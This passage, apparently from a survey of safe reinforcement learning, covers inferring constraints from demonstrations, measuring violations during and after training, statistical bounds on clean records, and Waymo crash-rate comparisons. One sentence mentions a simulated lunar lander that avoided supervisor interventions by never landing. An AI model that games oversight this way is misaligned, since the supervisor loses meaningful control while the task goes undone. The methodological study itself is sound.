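Writing a cost by hand is difficult when people can recognise a violation but can't define it, as happened at the chiller plants. Some researchers therefore try to infer the limits from demonstrations. In a common approach, an algorithm trains a policy on the reward alone and compares its behaviour with the demonstrators'. If the policy often enters states that the demonstrators avoid, the algorithm raises the cost of those states and trains the policy again.

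*DRIVE* (2025) infers driving constraints as a map of places the car should not enter. At the start of training, the forbidden places were scattered at random. By the sixth pass through the data, they had begun to line up with real obstacles.

The study tested four decision methods on two sets of recorded traffic. All four had higher collision rates on the second set (3.3% to 3.8%) than on the first (0% to 1.4%), so constraints that work in one place may protect less well elsewhere. On the second set, the method with the best score for changes in speed (95%) also broke limits on speed and vehicle dynamics most often (32%), so a policy that does well on one inferred rule doesn't necessarily obey the others.

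The deeper problem is that recordings don't show why drivers avoid a lane. Drivers may stay out of an empty lane because it is reserved for buses, because it leads the wrong way, or out of habit. Only the bus lane is off limits, but an algorithm could infer that the others are too. It could also make the opposite mistake and infer that leaving the road is always acceptable where some nuPlan cars left the drivable area to get around cones.

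Feedback from a supervisor has a similar weakness, as with the simulated lunar lander that avoided interventions by never landing.

Demonstrations also don't provide a budget. If 2% of recorded trips include a road departure, someone still has to decide whether to accept that rate or remove those trips from the data.

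## How violations are counted during and after learning

Most papers report the cost of the finished policy, but a policy that ends up safe may have caused a lot of harm while it was learning. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained five algorithms to steer an agent towards a target without entering a forbidden area. The budget was 5 unsafe steps per 50-step episode. In the hardest version of the task, SAC-LB took no unsafe steps in testing, but about 110,000 of its million training steps (11%) were unsafe. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) had the same rate in training, and its finished policy averaged 8.3 unsafe steps per episode, which is over the budget.

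### Five measures for training

| Measure | Definition | Use | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Sum of all costs during training | Overall harm on a live system | Grows with the length of training |
| Cost per step | Total cost divided by the number of steps | Comparing runs of different lengths | A terrible start followed by safe behaviour looks like a steady run |
| Share of violating episodes | Episodes with at least one violation, divided by all episodes | Limits that nothing may cross even once | One unsafe step counts the same as 100 |
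| Worst excess | Largest amount by which a limit was exceeded | Limits where size determines damage | Ignores frequency, and one faulty reading can set it |
| Longest run | Most violating steps in a row | Harm that builds up over time | Ignores the size of the excess |

Theoretical work often aims only to slow the growth of total violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) allows violations during exploration and adds up how far the average cost at each step exceeds its limit, counting steps below the limit as zero. The aim is for this total to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If it grew with the square root of the number of episodes, for example, it might rise from 10 after 100 episodes to 100 after 10,000, while the average excess per episode fell from 0.1 to 0.01.

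Violation counts also depend on which actions the researchers include. Many algorithms explore with one policy and are tested with another that explores less. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) limits exploration when the predicted cost of exploring exceeds the budget, but acknowledges that early in training the predictions may be too poor for this limit to work. A count based only on test runs would miss the resulting violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots costs from separate test runs throughout training, which would add their own violations on real equipment.

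Papers define "violation" differently. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024), the violation ratio covers only policy updates where the cost is near the budget, and it allows a small margin. Read literally, this definition excludes a policy whose cost is three times the budget.

### Twelve hot readings

Suppose two controllers each cool a server room for 12 days, with a temperature reading every five minutes and a limit of 25°C. Each controller has 12 readings of 26°C, and each of these readings adds a cost of 1. Controller A has one hot reading a day, while controller B has all 12 in a row.

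| Measure | A: 12 isolated steps | B: one continuous hour |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 12 |
| Cost per step | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Share of days with a violation | 100% | 8% |
| Worst excess | 1°C | 1°C |
| Longest run | 1 step | 12 steps |

B even looks safer when measured by the share of days with a violation. For servers, B is probably worse, because heat has an hour to build up in the equipment. The same is true of an overloaded power line. Duration matters much less for a collision, since hitting a pedestrian is serious even if the violation lasts only one time step.

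Eckel and colleagues turned the longest run into a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC:

1. Divide training into thirds, so that a calm ending can't hide a dangerous start.
2. In each episode, find the longest run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates.
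4. Keep only the worst batches, such as the worst 10%, and average them.

Step 4 is essential. If each day in the cooling example is a batch, controller A scores 1/288 every day, while controller B scores 12/288 on one day and zero on the other 11. Both average 1/288 over the 12 days. Their averages differ only when calculated over the worst days alone.

In the forbidden-area task, CPO and the WCSAC algorithm both had a cost of 0.11 per step over training. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, or runs of 10 and 25 steps. Yet WCSAC's final policy had almost no violations, while CPO's exceeded the budget.

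Dividing cost by episode length corrects another distortion. A hopping robot that falls early has little time to accumulate cost. Eckel and colleagues found that a Lagrangian method had lower episode costs than SAC-LB early in training, but its episodes were much shorter. The Lagrangian method's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB.

The measure also has weaknesses, including its dependence on the number of episodes in a batch. Suppose one episode in ten has an unsafe run lasting half its length and the others have none. Averaged over all batches, the score is 0.05 with one episode per batch but about 0.33 with ten, although the behaviour is identical. CPO used ten episodes per batch and WCSAC used one, so the comparison above was, if anything, biased against CPO.

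A low EMCC can also mean that the policy no longer avoids unsafe steps to meet the limit. In one version of the task, the policy trained with the Lagrangian method took the shortest route through the forbidden area, with nine unsafe steps per episode and an EMCC of only 0.18. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve. Few studies seem to have used the measure so far.

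### Swings around the budget

Lagrangian methods are easy to add to an existing algorithm, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the swings around the budget described in the first section are a serious problem.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* shows these swings in cost over 10 million training steps in each of four simulated tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had some of the highest rewards, but its costs fluctuated heavily. The 2020 update markedly reduced the highest costs, and P3O's costs fluctuated less in exchange for a slightly lower reward.

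The case study removes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, then judges the swings in cost by the highest cost and by how often the cost stays below the budget. This filter can remove the violations that matter most. If 99 episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 100, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the filter would delete the only dangerous episode and the highest reported cost would be 0.

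*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports how often the cost exceeded the budget during training. In a box-pushing task, PPO exceeded it 68% of the time with the standard update, 62% with the 2020 update and 42% with the study's own. With TRPO, another algorithm, the study's update exceeded the budget 29% of the time and had an average cost of 20.5. That average was within the budget if the budget was 25, as is common in these tasks.

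The new update works partly by tightening the budget gradually, from the untrained policy's cost to the real budget. If the policy starts at a cost of 60 and the real budget is 25, the temporary budget might be 51 after 10 updates, 32 after 30 and 26 after 50. This deliberately allows some early violations, but tightening faster can be worse. In a simulated race car task, tightening 2.5 times as fast raised the violation rate from 33% to 63%.

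Researchers usually repeat training with several random seeds and plot the average, which can make the swings disappear. Suppose the budget is 25 and two runs swing in opposite directions:

| | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Run 2 | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If two runs have a cost budget of 25 and switch between 15 and 35 at opposite times, their average is exactly on budget at every update, although each run exceeds it half of the time. Shading the spread between runs doesn't solve this problem, because the plot would look the same if one run stayed at 15 and the other at 35. Calculating the violation rate within each run before averaging solves it.

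*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) found that the unsafe fraction oscillated under two Lagrangian methods in driving tasks, while its own method converged more steadily. All of its models used the same seed, so these results do not show whether the oscillation is typical.

Swings in cost during training also affect which policy researchers end up with. A run stopped at an arbitrary moment may end when the cost is at a peak. Choosing the saved version with the lowest measured cost selects for lucky results as well as safe policies, so researchers need to test the chosen policy again on fresh episodes.

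### Averages and tails in the finished policy

After training, researchers can run the same policy as many times as they like, but its mean cost still doesn't show how often it violates the constraint. In the ADRC study's tests with a simulated swimming robot, TRPO with the 2020 update had a lower mean cost than PPO with the same update (21.3 versus 22.4) but a higher violation rate (38% versus 28%).

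*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. To find it at 1%, a researcher sorts the episodes by cost and averages the worst 1%. A simpler tail measure is the 99% quantile, the cost that 99% of episodes do not exceed. *Saute RL* (2022) gives quantiles for a task in which a simulated car drives to goals. The figures come from training, but they show how the measures differ:

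| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Standard Lagrangian update | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| 2020 Lagrangian update | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian method with CVaR | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté, which adds safety information to the state | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The 2020 update had a lower mean cost than the unconstrained algorithm but a worse 99% quantile. Sauté's 99% quantile was zero, so at most 1% of its episodes had any cost. Since its mean cost was 0.22, those episodes must have averaged at least 22. The quantile misses this because it marks only where the worst 1% of episodes begins. CVaR at 1% averages the cost over those episodes and would be 22.

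CVaR, the mean cost of a chosen share of the worst episodes, is informative only if that share is small enough. Eckel and colleagues use the worst half, and when costs are never negative, CVaR for that half can't exceed twice the mean of all episodes. In one of their tests the mean was 11.61 and CVaR was 23.23, so the only added information is that the better half of the episodes had no cost. A smaller share requires more testing, since the worst 1% of 1,000 episodes is only 10 episodes.

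Even a large test consists mostly of ordinary conditions. A *stress test* deliberately changes one condition, such as the line ratings in the transmission benchmark, to find out where the policy starts to fail. Its violation rate is a poor guide to normal operation unless one knows how common the condition is. Suppose a cooling policy breaks its limit on 20% of heatwave days and 0.1% of other days. If 1% of days are heatwave days, the policy breaks its limit on about 0.3% of all days, and about two thirds of those violations happen in heatwaves.

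When researchers test a policy with noisy sensors, the noise should affect the policy's input but not the violation count. In a simulator, they can count violations from the true temperature, but in a real room they need a second sensor to measure it.

### How much a clean record proves

A test without violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If each trial has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

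**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

After 1,000 scenarios without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about three per 1,000 scenarios, or 0.3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The rule also applies to time. The experiments in the two Chinese server rooms lasted about 2,000 hours without a reported violation. This gives an upper bound of 3/2,000 per hour, or about 13 violations a year. Showing that violations happen at most once a year would take three years without one. Showing that a car has at most one collision per 10,000 km would take 30,000 km without a collision, or about 230,000 replayed scenarios of 130 metres. If one violation occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

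The rule assumes independent trials, but neighbouring time steps are not independent. If a server room is at 22°C now, it will almost certainly be below 25°C in five minutes, so the next reading adds very little evidence. The voltage study with a software operator had about 45,600 voltages without a violation, but they came from only 50 episodes. Treating every voltage as a separate trial would give a bound of 0.007% of voltages, which is far too tight because voltages on one feeder rise and fall together. For the server rooms, the 13 violations a year are best read as 13 separate incidents, each of which could last five minutes or several hours.

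A bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A record without violations in mild weather, however long, gives no bound for a heatwave. If engineers replace the servers, recalibrate a sensor or retrain the policy, the old record may no longer apply. The controller at the chiller plants retrained every day, so no single version built up a long record.

### Crash rates on public roads

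Driverless taxis have by far the longest public safety record of any learned driving system. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared the taxi company Waymo with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and their paper is still a preprint. The comparison took four steps:

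1. They collected the crash reports that US companies must file for automated vehicles. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents with the automation switched off, among others, which left 736 crashes.
2. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 159 crashes passed, including possible cases.
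3. They kept the 64 that involved Waymo cars operating without a driver. No other company published enough mileage to calculate a rate.
4. They divided these crashes by about 50 million miles and did the same for human drivers with police records, leaving out motorways for both.

Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

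*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, analysed 56.7 million miles of driving. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. Waymo itself reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77.

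Such comparisons can easily mislead if they use different units. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, US drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash involving one of its vehicles, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the right benchmark for its count.

Even at this scale, fatal crashes are too rare for a reliable comparison. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance. If Waymo's true rate equaled the human rate, it would still have had no fatal crashes about a third of the time. The upper bound on its rate, 3 per 50 million miles, is nearly three times the human rate. The longer record provides much stronger evidence on serious injuries, since Waymo's figures imply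 about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers.

Differences in exposure also affect the results. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be injured. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as an attentive person.

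These figures describe an entire service, including its sensors, choice of roads and remote assistance, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To isolate it, a company would have to run two versions that differed only in their training. At Waymo's crash rate, each version would have about 13 police-reportable crashes in 10 million miles, far too few to detect a difference of 20%.

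The figures also cover driving after deployment, not during learning. Another 25 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened while a person was supervising the automation, but the company doesn't publish the mileage for those trips, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate.

### What a report should state

- The physical limit, the cost, the budget and the discount factor, and whether "violation" means crossing the limit or exceeding the budget.
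- Whether an episode ends at the first violation.
- All violations during training, including those from exploration and test runs, and the number of steps.
- How often each training run exceeded its budget and its highest cost, with no outliers removed.
- The worst excess and the longest run of violating steps.
- How the researchers chose the finished policy, and whether a filter or supervisor was active in testing.
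- The number of independent test episodes and an upper bound on the violation rate, even if the count is zero.
- Stress-test results, separately from those in ordinary conditions.
- Task performance, and the same safety measures for the existing controller or human drivers.
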